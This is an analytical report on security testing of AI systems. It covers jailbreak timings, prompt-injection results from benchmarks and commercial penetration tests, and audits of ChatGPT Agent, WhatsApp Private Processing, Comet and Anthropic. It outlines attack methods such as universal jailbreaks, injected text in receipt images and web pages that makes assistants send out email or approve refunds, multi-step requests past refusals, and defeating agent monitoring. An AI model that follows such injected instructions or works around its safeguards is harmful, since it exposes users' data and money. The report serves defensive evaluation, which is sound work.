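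Success rates depend on how many bad attempts people make. AISI avoids this problem by recording how long its experts take to reach a fixed goal. The goal is a universal jailbreak that gets the model to comply with most of the harmful requests its developer trained it to refuse.

The best-known result is in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It compares biological misuse tests on two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system in ten minutes and the second in just over seven hours, about 40 times as long.

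Part of that increase arises because the times exclude earlier work by other people. According to AISI's full report, the ten-minute attack used an already public weakness that someone else had spent an unknown amount of time discovering, while the seven-hour attack was new. The figures are a fair measure of how long each attack would have taken a well-informed expert at the time, but they probably exaggerate how much harder the second system was to break from scratch. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. AISI adds that a model's compliance doesn't show that its answers were correct or that a novice could use them, and that a novice would need far longer to develop the attack.

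Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that some recent systems still gave way to simple, publicly available jailbreaks. The same model could be much easier to break on other subjects than on biology, which is one of the most heavily defended. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies gives the time needed to break a model as five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models with downloadable weights are easier still to break, about 15 times by Davies's figures, because a user can switch off any separate monitoring and cheaply train the refusals away.

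AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work developers put into safeguards and which systems they chose to protect. An owner therefore can't assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make an assistant more secure.

The results from 2026 come from tests of hacking rather than biology. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is slightly less than the seven needed in the earlier biology test, but this doesn't mean safeguards have become weaker, because developers have generally guarded more strongly against biological misuse than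 against hacking.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, then improved its defences against them. The security vendor Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's system card, that AISI, an outside tester, still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and blocked them before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

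GPT-5.6 Sol nonetheless withstood the attacks used for FAR.AI's leaderboard. OpenAI had blocked AISI's jailbreaks by the time it released the model, and AISI and FAR.AI may have used different requests and put in different amounts of effort. Still, a buyer who read only the leaderboard would overestimate the model's safeguards, and one who read only AISI's findings might think anyone could easily break them.

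Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. If developers withhold some models, AISI's published times may no longer represent the strongest systems.

### Scoring the request and the response separately

Experiments also differ in what they count as a failure, which is especially hard to define for hacking because defenders and criminals ask for much the same things. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI deals with this. In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability, such as breaking in or stealing data, and 20 tactics for persuading a model to help.

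An AI grader counted a response as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 800. All the closed frontier models stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

Under Scale's fuller scoring method, graders first decide how harmful the request is before reading the response, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look suspicious. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, working code brings a user closer to causing harm than an explanation of the attack does, because the user no longer has to write the code and only has to choose a victim.

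The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. For example, if a model writes a working tool that scans for weaknesses, Scale rates the finding medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user had named a target. Graders also consider the whole conversation, so an attacker can't avoid a high score by asking for a tool in three harmless-looking pieces.

This is clearly better than marking every mention of ransomware as a failure. Scale can also detect excessive caution by asking about one topic in four ways and checking that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises. But the published percentages count only violations, so a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. A company choosing a model for its security staff would also need to know how often each one refuses legitimate work.

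The test is also fixed, with a single message per conversation. Oathout and colleagues themselves advise testing a model as attackers use it, as an agent that writes and runs code, and having security experts examine what it builds. Given what CAISI and Nasr and colleagues found, a score below 1% on a fixed set is weak evidence about an attacker who adapts. The 44% is stronger evidence, because an attacker doesn't need to be clever if the model answers such requests when they are simply sent.

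Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and governments, so it benefits if readers conclude that models differ greatly and that measuring the difference takes specialist skill. Some of its customers may also have made the models it tested. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and the gap between 44% and 1% is too large to come from small grading choices. But Scale wrote the prompts, defined a violation and ran the grader, so another laboratory would need to repeat the test before anyone relied on smaller differences between the closed models.

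### What the practice environments leave out

These experiments must be repeated many times under identical conditions, so they use invented companies with invented data. The simulated bank in AgentDojo has no customers and no employees who would phone someone about an odd payment. The results can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a system's owner.

In Gray Swan's second contest, attackers could read the entire conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who sends a doctored letter to the bank's customers would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because 464 volunteers in a three-week contest won't have found the best possible attacks. The attackers also couldn't send a second message after seeing the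 agent's response, as a real customer of the bank could.

An agent's permissions matter at least as much as the attack success rate. In an experiment, the researchers decide which tools the agent has and what those tools will accept. The bank's assistant still occasionally sends improper requests to the refund service, which now rejects them, but each would count as a success if the attack success rate were measured at the model.

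Real documents also differ from test documents. A detector that flags few harmless messages in a benchmark might flag many more among millions of customers' letters, some of which contain phrases like "please ignore my previous instructions" for legitimate reasons. The bank would then have to make the detector less strict or pay people to read the messages it blocked.

The experiments barely tested whether anyone would notice an attack. Gray Swan's second contest came closest, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it. But an AI grader decided whether the reply looked normal. Nobody showed it to a customer expecting a different answer, or to a fraud team that could see the account's history.

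## Results from commercial penetration tests and surveys

Commercial testing firms see much of what the experiments leave out, because the assistants they attack have real permissions and often real documents. Several firms publish yearly counts of their findings. These counts show which weaknesses recur and how often owners fix them, but they are a poor measure of how insecure AI systems are in general.

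### How often testers find something serious

CyberCX (2026), an Australian security company owned by Accenture, reports that half of its 2025 penetration tests of AI applications found at least one severe weakness. *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), an unofficial summary of the full report by Vedeneev, O'Shannessy and colleagues, gives the comparable figure for web applications as 26% and defines "severe" as rated critical or high.

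The American firm Cobalt reports in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) that 32% of the findings from AI tests were high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses Cobalt's records, covers more than 16,500 tests of all kinds. BreachLock rated 12.7% of the findings from its AI tests critical or high, a larger share than for any other kind of test it runs, according to its *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026).

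| Firm | What it counted | AI systems | Comparison | Tests of all kinds | AI tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCX | Tests with at least one severe finding | 50% | 26% for web applications | Over 7,500 in three years | The company's announcement gives no number |
| Cobalt | Findings rated high risk | 32% | 12% for all tests | Over 16,500 in five years | The public summaries give no number |
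| BreachLock | Findings rated critical or high | 12.7% | Lower for every other kind of test | 4,970 in one year | Apparently about 100 |

AI tests are a small part of each collection. CyberCX runs about 2,500 tests a year, and roughly three quarters are tests of web applications, external networks or internal networks. Twenty other services, including AI testing, account for the remaining 600 or so. If only 20 of those were AI tests and ten had a severe finding, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 27% to 73%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap with web applications.

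The smallest total that fits all of Cobalt's percentages for individual weaknesses is about 400 AI findings, although a multiple of that would also fit. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) found that every test in that year's sample turned up at least one reportable problem. If that is still true, 400 findings would mean at most 400 AI tests. The estimate of 100 AI tests for BreachLock comes from its chart of test types, which seems to put AI at 2% of the total. BreachLock's founder, Seemant Sehgal, calls the sample "early".

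The firms' rates can't be compared with one another because CyberCX's percentages, unlike Cobalt's, depend on how many findings its testers write up. If a test produces ten findings and each independently has a 12% chance of being high risk, the test has a 72% chance of containing at least one high-risk finding.

Cobalt and BreachLock count very different kinds of findings. BreachLock records about 107 findings per test, compared with about nine at CyberCX. More than half of BreachLock's findings are cryptographic failures, such as expired certificates. Many of these are minor, which lowers the share of serious findings in its ordinary tests. This helps explain why BreachLock's worst result, 12.7%, is only slightly above Cobalt's average of 12%.

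In CyberCX's records, tests of AI systems had severe findings less often than tests of some other targets. 71% of internal network tests had one, as did 78% of tests of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts. Web applications are still the fairest comparison, because people use most AI assistants through one.

### Ordinary faults and model faults

Many of the weaknesses in AI systems are outside the model. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) reports that SQL injection, an old database flaw, was the most common finding in the firm's 2024 AI tests, at 19.4%. Prompt injection accounted for 11.5%. Stored cross-site scripting, a familiar web flaw that lets an attacker leave code on a page to run in other visitors' browsers, made up 9.7%.

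Prompt injection is by far the most common weakness in Cobalt's 2026 figures, at 37.6%. The increase from the earlier percentage may have come from testers getting better at finding it or from more applications reading outside material. But the 2026 breakdown names only AI-specific weaknesses and may cover a longer period, so the two percentages don't show that prompt injection has tripled.

CyberCX's and Cobalt's lists overlap a good deal, and most of the entries involve the software around the model.

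| Recurring weakness | What goes wrong | Where an owner can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection and cross-site scripting | The application runs an attacker's text as code | Ordinary web code |
| Insecure output handling | The application passes the model's text to other software without checking it | Ordinary web code |
| Excessive agency | The model can read or do more than its task requires | Permissions |
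| Identity held in the prompt | The user can talk the model into treating them as somebody else | A login check outside the model |
| Poorly secured tool connections | A tool server or the application doesn't check who is making a request | The connection's authentication |
| Prompt injection | The model follows an attacker's instructions | Only partly, by limiting what the model can do |
| Weak guardrails or content filters | The model reveals secrets or produces abuse | Partly, with better filters or further training |

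Storing the user's identity in the prompt is a particularly bad design. CyberCX's testers found applications that relied only on text the model had read to identify the person for whom it was performing an action. As with the bank's refund rule, the right prompt could overwrite that text, and a conventional access check would remove the problem.

The poorly secured connections often involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) says MCP leaves developers to build their own login and permission checks, which they often get wrong. Kroll, a consultancy, completed over 100 assessments of systems with generative AI components in 2025. It describes several unnamed clients' systems but doesn't give a rate of serious findings.

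One of Kroll's clients, a retailer, has a refund assistant much like the invented bank's. Customers upload a photograph of a receipt, the AI checks the purchase, and doubtful claims go to a member of staff. Kroll's testers laid text over the image and got the assistant to approve a refund immediately. Another client, an online pharmacy, had a filter in front of its chatbot to catch prompt injection, but the testers got past it and made the chatbot give inaccurate information about medicines. An access check could have protected the retailer's money, but it wouldn't have corrected the pharmacy chatbot's answers, because the harm there came from the text itself.

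Some attacks take several steps. Cobalt describes a financial analysis tool that refused direct requests for restricted data, but its tester led the model through a series of intermediate requests until it went beyond its intended limits.

### Why owners leave AI findings open

Cobalt's clients had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk findings from AI tests, the lowest rate for any type of system. The rate for APIs was 77.3%. Cobalt says that two high-risk AI findings stay open for each one that a client fixes, but a fix rate of 38.4% means that about 1.6 stay open.

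Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's technology chief, mainly blames the models. He says in Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* that clients often can't directly fix faults inside a model. This is plausible for a company that rents its model, as the bank does.

Prompt injection can't fully explain the low repair rate for high-risk AI findings if Cobalt's figures all describe the same set of findings. It makes up 37.6% of AI findings, and 34.4% of those are high risk, so it accounts for about 40% of all high-risk AI findings. If clients had fixed everything except prompt injection, the repair rate would have been about 60%. It was 38%, so they must have left at least a third of the other high-risk findings open. Some of these may also be flaws in the model, but excessive permissions and unchecked output are within a client's control.

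Other testers and security vendors attribute slow or missing repairs to how companies work. In CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026), Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com says developers know the standard fix for SQL injection but have none for a chain of prompt injections. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks adds that engineering, security, legal, purchasing and business teams often share responsibility for an AI project, which slows repairs. Cobalt's 2025 report also describes security teams joining projects late, under pressure to approve them, and companies choosing to accept the risk. These explanations fit the numbers, but they are the opinions of experienced practitioners, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes.

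It is also harder to say when an AI finding is fixed. One testing firm might close the bank's refund finding because the thief no longer gets any money, while another might leave it open because the injection still works on the model.

BreachLock's repair rate is even lower, at 4.3% of all findings and 5.3% of critical ones. Both figures cover every kind of test, and the first includes the many minor network findings, so neither is strong evidence about AI.

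### Whether repair has improved

Clients had resolved 21% of serious AI findings when Cyentia analysed the records for Cobalt's 2025 report, and 38% when it did so for the 2026 edition, which looks like a large improvement. The 2025 edition defines "serious" as high and very high risk, while the 2026 edition uses the term "high risk", which probably means the same thing.

The periods overlap, however. The first figure covers AI tests from 2022 to early 2025, and the second comes from five years of records that probably include most of the same tests, so 38% is unlikely to be the repair rate for the findings added in the new edition alone. If the new edition added as many findings as the old one contained, and clients fixed no more of the old ones, they would have had to fix 55% of the new findings to bring the total to 38%. More probably, clients also used the extra year to fix some of the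 old ones. Clients had resolved a larger share of the known problems, but it remains unclear how quickly they now fix new ones.

The time that successful repairs take has risen from 19 days to 36. Cobalt argues that this is a good sign, because clients who once fixed only the easy problems have moved on to harder ones. That could be right, but clients might also simply have become slower. Both numbers leave out findings that nobody has fixed, which are the majority. (The 2025 report calls its figure a mean and the 2026 article calls both medians, which is another reason not to make too much of the change.)

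Comparing AI with other systems takes similar care, because the two editions calculate their overall resolution rates differently. In the 2025 edition, clients resolved 69% of serious findings from all tests. That figure pools every client's findings, so a few large clients with many open problems can lower it. The 2026 edition instead gives the rate for the median organisation, which resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. The API rate is a better comparison for the 38%.

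### Who is in the data

The clients in these records chose to pay for a test, so their results may not be representative. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website that analysed CyberCX's results, organisations that don't test regularly probably have more severe weaknesses. The results could also overstate the typical severity of weaknesses, since a company with one harmless chatbot and one that can move money will usually pay to test the second.

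AI systems may do worse than web applications partly because they have been tested less. Many companies have tested their websites every year for a decade and fixed the worst faults. A first test of an old website might have results as bad as those for AI. CyberCX says its conversations with customers about testing AI went from a handful a year to daily within two years, so many of its AI tests were probably the system's first.

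Each firm also grades severity in its own way and agrees its own scopes. CyberCX's list of AI weaknesses includes biased answers and profanity. In one Cobalt case, testers persuaded a tutoring chatbot to discuss human reproduction with schoolchildren. Some testers would call that a high risk to the company's reputation, while others wouldn't treat it as a security problem. Cobalt's testers also slowed a fraud detection service by sending it large numbers of difficult requests. The bank's contract ruled out such an attack, so its report could not have included that finding.

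Criminals may never exploit a weakness that testers find. Financial companies had the lowest rate of severe findings in CyberCX's records, at 22%, but the largest share of incidents in the firm's separate report on real attacks. CyberCX attributes this to criminals going where the money is.

Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), which draws on a survey of 450 security professionals, reports that 19% of organisations had experienced an AI security incident, while another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The most common type of incident, at 44%, involved "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without approval, compared with 34% for prompt injection. A penetration test of an approved assistant wouldn't normally reveal that employees were pasting customer records into an unapproved one.

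All these publishers sell testing, and their commercial interest shows most in how they present the results. BreachLock reports that 100% of the AI applications it tested had a weakness from OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language models, but the list is broad and even a minor fault counts. BreachLock's *Security by the Numbers* (2026) says testers found prompt injection in 28% of applications, but also calls it the most common finding "at 28%", which could mean 28% of findings. If the first reading is right, testers found no prompt injection in 72% of the applications, which would be a surprisingly good result.

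Cobalt, which sells continuous testing programmes, reports that organisations with such programmes are 4.5 times more likely than others to fix critical findings within three days. Companies that can afford continuous testing can probably also afford more engineers, so the comparison doesn't show that continuous testing speeds up repairs.

### What organisations say about their own testing

Surveys can reach organisations that never hired the firm publishing the results, but they rely on self-reporting. For its 2025 report, Cobalt commissioned a survey asking 450 security practitioners, managers and executives whether their organisations regularly carried out security assessments, including penetration tests, of products that use generative AI. In the body of the report, 66% did. One heading says only one third did, while the text below it says one third did not. The heading is almost certainly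 a mistake, but a Cobalt announcement from January 2026, *Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap* (Business Wire, 2026), also says "only one-third".

Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* reports that 95% of firms had penetration-tested their generative AI applications in the past year. This can be consistent with the lower figure of 66%, since a company can test once without testing regularly. But a company could answer yes to both survey questions even if its own staff did the testing and attacked only the website, not the model.

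The breakdown by industry is much weaker evidence. Every result quoted for education is 33%, 67% or 100%, as it would be with three respondents, yet Cobalt suggests that the education sector overestimates its own security.

The answers also depend on who replies. In the 2026 survey, which had equal numbers of leaders and practitioners, 57% of senior executives but only 15% of practitioners said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs. If executives are similarly optimistic about how often their companies test AI, the 66% is too high.

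Lagonsin (2026) also reports, in *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*, that 86% of surveyed organisations deploy suppliers' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% rank third-party software among their top risks. The 86% covers software in general and could include companies that made a single exception. Even so, it suggests that few buyers insist on a test report, which leaves suppliers little commercial reason to pay for a thorough one.

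### Programmes in Singapore and Hong Kong

Singapore has tried to increase demand for outside testing by pairing companies with testers. In February 2025, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. IMDA says the pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI. These organisations came from ten industries, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025).

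The rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* avoided several problems with the commercial records. Each application had to be live or on its way to release. The tester had to be an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application, and it had to test the whole application, not only the underlying model. The foundation reasoned that a hospital's system needs to be more reliable than a general chatbot and has more parts that can fail.

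The pilot produced 17 case studies, published in May 2025, but no overall rate of weaknesses. It was as much about reliability as security. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes the voluntary testing guidelines that followed, which cover two clear security problems, data leaks and vulnerability to attack, as well as invented facts and undesirable content.

The pilot showed that testing still needed human experts at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*. Commercial testers have had the same experience, though AI models have become much better at this work since the pilot. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025 and is still running. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) says it connects companies with specialist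 testers and is intended to inform testing standards and help a market for outside testing grow.

Outside companies have a different role in Hong Kong's similar-sounding programme. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, runs a generative AI sandbox with Cyberport, a government-backed technology centre. Banks can use the sandbox to develop and try out AI in a controlled setting. HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) names ten banks and four technology partners, including Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. The proposed uses included helping to decide on loans and reporting suspicious transactions.

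The second group is larger. The HKMA chose 27 uses, involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners, from more than 60 proposals, with trials due to begin in early 2026 (HKMA, 2025). The Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation second cohort of Gen AI Sandbox* describes new workshops that bring banks and technology providers together early, including one on deepfake attacks. Officials report that the main change since the first group is that banks have moved from finding out what AI can do to working out how to use it securely.

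The technology partners in Hong Kong help banks build and try out their systems, whereas Singapore's rules required a tester who had no part in building them. A bank that has completed the Hong Kong sandbox may have tested its assistant carefully but would still need to hire someone else to attack it. Some of the second group's projects use one AI system to check another's output, according to finews.asia's *HKMA Unveils New Batch of Testers for AI Sandbox*. The checking system can make the same kinds of mistakes as the AI graders in security tests, so the banks will need people to review a sample of its decisions.

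## What named engagements and bug bounties found and what lay outside their scope

Some testing firms, AI companies and researchers have published accounts of tests on named products, with details that yearly totals don't show. The fuller accounts describe what access and how much time the testers had, what they found and what they didn't test.

These cases are a biased sample. Trail of Bits, an American security consultancy, made one of the reports below public at its client's request, after checking two rounds of fixes. A client with an embarrassing report can usually keep it private. Independent researchers rarely publish attacks that failed, which biases the sample the other way. So the cases can't show how often outside tests find serious flaws, but they are good evidence of how testers find them and which parts of a system nobody examined.

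### Government testers and ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government centre that wrote the new attacks for AgentDojo, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer and a web browser to carry out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system worked, and they later attacked the released product.

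The testers found two previously unknown, conventional security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other security measures made both useless to an attacker. They then got past those measures by combining the flaws with a prompt injection attack that took over the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

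OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The fix probably closed the two conventional flaws, since nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection. OpenAI doesn't say which part it fixed, how many attempts the 50% figure is based on, or whether CAISI retested the product.

A team that rated the two flaws separately would have reported both as minor. Testers who specialize only in prompt injection might never have found the flaws, and conventional testers might not have thought to reach them by hijacking the agent. An owner who hires one firm to test the website and another to test the model could easily miss an attack like this, because it exploits both.

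VentureBeat reports that FAR.AI also tested ChatGPT Agent, for 40 hours, and found three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI was more worried about the design of the safeguards, which relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used its tools. An attacker who defeated the monitoring might face few other defenses. FAR.AI and CAISI may have had different tasks, but a reader who knew only that 40 hours of testing had found three partial vulnerabilities would have thought the product safer than it was.

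AISI, the British institute, had much deeper access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models monitoring conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so the testers could attack the others separately. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August 2025, as OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again.

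AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product's code, and others to further training for the classifiers, the programs that flag harmful messages. One group of faults came from the product's configuration, which let harmful content in or out by routes that the moderation system didn't check. These faults had little to do with how well the models recognised danger, and testers who had only sent prompts to the model would not have found them.

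According to OpenAI, by the end of the testing, building a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts, so a real attacker would probably be banned before finishing. That prediction is reasonable, but AISI didn't test it because OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers.

### Two audits of the same WhatsApp service

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, which is a problem when a user wants an AI model on Meta's servers to summarise a chat. To allow this, Meta's Private Processing system decrypts the messages only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the engineers who run the machine shouldn't be able to look into. Before the phone sends anything, it requests a signed statement of which software the machine is running and compares this with a version that the internet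 company Cloudflare has signed as approved. Another company, Fastly, relays the requests so that Meta can't tell who sent them.

Meta hired two consultancies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to examine WhatsApp Private Processing before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' work, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's.

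| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 engineer-weeks, plus five engineer-days to check repairs | 115 person-days, including retests |
| Access | Source code, documents and working machines | Source code, documents and development versions |
| Findings | 28, eight of them high severity | 21, none above medium risk |
| State of repairs | 16 resolved, four partly resolved, eight unresolved | 16 fixed, one not fixed, four that Meta accepted as risks |
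| Left out | Physical attacks, planned features and other companies' software | Other companies' services and the outside code that the service depends on |

The firms spent about 180 working days in total on one feature, far more testing than the invented bank could afford for its assistant. They also had the source code, which most attackers wouldn't have.

Trail of Bits and NCC Group both found that the phone fetched an encryption key from Meta. If Meta had sent one person a distinctive key, it could have recognised that person's requests, which would have defeated the purpose of sending them through Fastly. Fastly now distributes the encryption-key settings. Trail of Bits also found that somebody controlling the host machine could inject settings that compromised the sealed environment. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings and checks their values. NCC Group found that the host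 could add network connections through which private messages might leak, and Meta fixed that too.

Both reports are public, so readers can see how far two expert firms agree about one system. Their findings appear to include about six clear matches.

| Weakness | Trail of Bits' severity | NCC Group's risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| The phone gets an important key from Meta | Medium | Medium |
| The phone doesn't fully check the version of the processor's internal software | High | Low |
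| The checks don't prove that the machine belongs to Meta | High | Low |
| Approval for one type of program could pass as approval for another | High | Low |
| Approvals for old software never expire | Informational | Medium |
| The size of encrypted messages gives hints about their content | Low | Informational |

The firms gave the same rating only once, partly because NCC Group combines the possible harm and the difficulty of the attack in one rating, while Trail of Bits scores them separately. That could explain why NCC Group rated three of the high-severity problems low, but not why it rated expired approvals as more serious than Trail of Bits did. NCC Group was concerned that an attacker could keep using an old version with known vulnerabilities indefinitely. An owner who fixes only "high" findings would have fixed different problems depending on which firm it hired.

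With six matches, the capture-recapture formula estimates 28 × 21 / 6 = 98 weaknesses in total, of which the firms found 43 between them. If two more of the similar-looking findings are the same, the estimate falls to about 74. Neither figure is reliable, because the firms emphasised different parts of the system and Meta was changing the code as they worked. Many of the weaknesses would also be trivial, since 12 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings were only informational. Still, most of each firm's findings were not reported by the other, so the second audit was clearly worth its cost.

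Very little of this concerns the AI model. Eleven of Trail of Bits' findings fall under cryptography. NCC Group did examine prompt injection and judged it no serious risk, because the model has no tools and the worst result would be a wrong summary. But it reported one way to steal a conversation. Someone who joined a chat late and couldn't see the earlier messages could post an instruction that made the summary include a link. Another member who clicked the link would send the conversation to the attacker. NCC Group rated the finding low because everyone in the chat could see the instruction, and Meta fixed it. If Meta later lets the model read images, an attacker could hide the instruction in an image, and a member might unknowingly forward the image to a chat the attacker had never joined.

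Neither firm tested Fastly or Cloudflare, although NCC Group's conclusion that Meta can't target individual users assumes that Meta doesn't collude with either of them. Both firms also largely assumed that the processors' built-in security works. NCC Group says these technologies are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". NCC Group only briefly considered the risk of an insider adding malicious code and the risk of a backdoor hidden in third-party code, and it warns that the version it examined may differ from the one Meta launched.

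A short summary can make an audit sound more conclusive than it was. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm found several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, and that Meta has patched them all. The full report, completed months earlier, lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved. Meta couldn't yet fully prove that its processors were free of tampering, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from its source code to check that it matched Meta's description. Meta may have finished those repairs before the summary came out.

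### An audit of the Comet browser

Trail of Bits also tested Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, for the search company Perplexity in April 2025. The assistant can read the page the user is looking at, search the browsing history and operate the browser, including on websites where the user has logged in. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) explains that the testers first mapped how data could move between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. They used the map to identify which of the assistant's tools an attacker could use to steal private data.

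They then built five attacks from four prompt injection techniques. In each, a user asks the assistant to summarise a web page that the attacker controls, and the assistant fetches the user's emails from Gmail and sends them to the attacker. Some pages imitated security checks, and others imitated instructions from the user or the system.

One attack worked only because of spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident. When they corrected the mistakes, the assistant identified the message as fraudulent and ignored it. Changing an attack's wording can therefore make a retest misleading. If Perplexity had tested its repair with the corrected version, the test would have passed whether or not the repair worked.

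Perplexity's head of security, Kyle Polley, says the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". On 20 August 2025, however, the rival browser maker Brave disclosed that hidden text on a web page could still make Comet's assistant hand over passwords and one-time login codes. PPC Land reports that several organisations found serious flaws in Comet between August and October. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, explains that Brave was developing its own assistant to browse and complete transactions, so Brave has a commercial interest here. But the attack it disclosed is the same kind that Trail of Bits had demonstrated months earlier.

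Polley's statement and Brave's finding can both be true, because Perplexity may have blocked the attacks the testers showed it without preventing similar ones. Trail of Bits' account gives no hours, success rates or retest results, so readers can't tell how thoroughly anyone checked the repairs. All five attacks also aimed to steal email after a request for a summary. The account doesn't describe attempts to make the assistant buy something or change a setting, which could be harder to undo.

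### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

In the most disputed case of 2026, the startup Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty, without having been hired by Anthropic. Cathedral was founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency and sells AI security tools to government and business. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports, from a draft the *Washington Post* had reviewed, that Cathedral told Anthropic in October that the agents had found ways into internal systems.

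Cathedral says its agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal chat messages on Slack. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, and Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, put that speed in their headlines. Anthropic adds that the researchers had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They then got in through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales.

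The failed days are a good sign about Anthropic's own code, but the 12-hour figure doesn't include them. They make little difference for the company as a whole, because a thief who wants salary records can use whichever supplier's software leads to them.

The two companies largely agree on what Cathedral reached. Anthropic confirms that Cathedral accessed a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which included business contacts at customers and partners and some basic user account records. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s reporting, adds that some of the Slack messages discussed advanced AI models. Anthropic says the researchers didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

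Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral's draft describes a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology, and calls the findings a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. The published facts favour Anthropic's view, since none of them shows that the same route led any closer to the weights. But "limited" does not mean harmless, because a spy could use salaries, job offers and internal discussions to recruit or blackmail an employee.

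Detection is harder to judge. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also says it found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a repair, and it informed federal officials. Anthropic responded quickly, but its account doesn't show how much the researchers had read before the first alert, or whether Anthropic would have noticed an intruder who moved slowly over several weeks.

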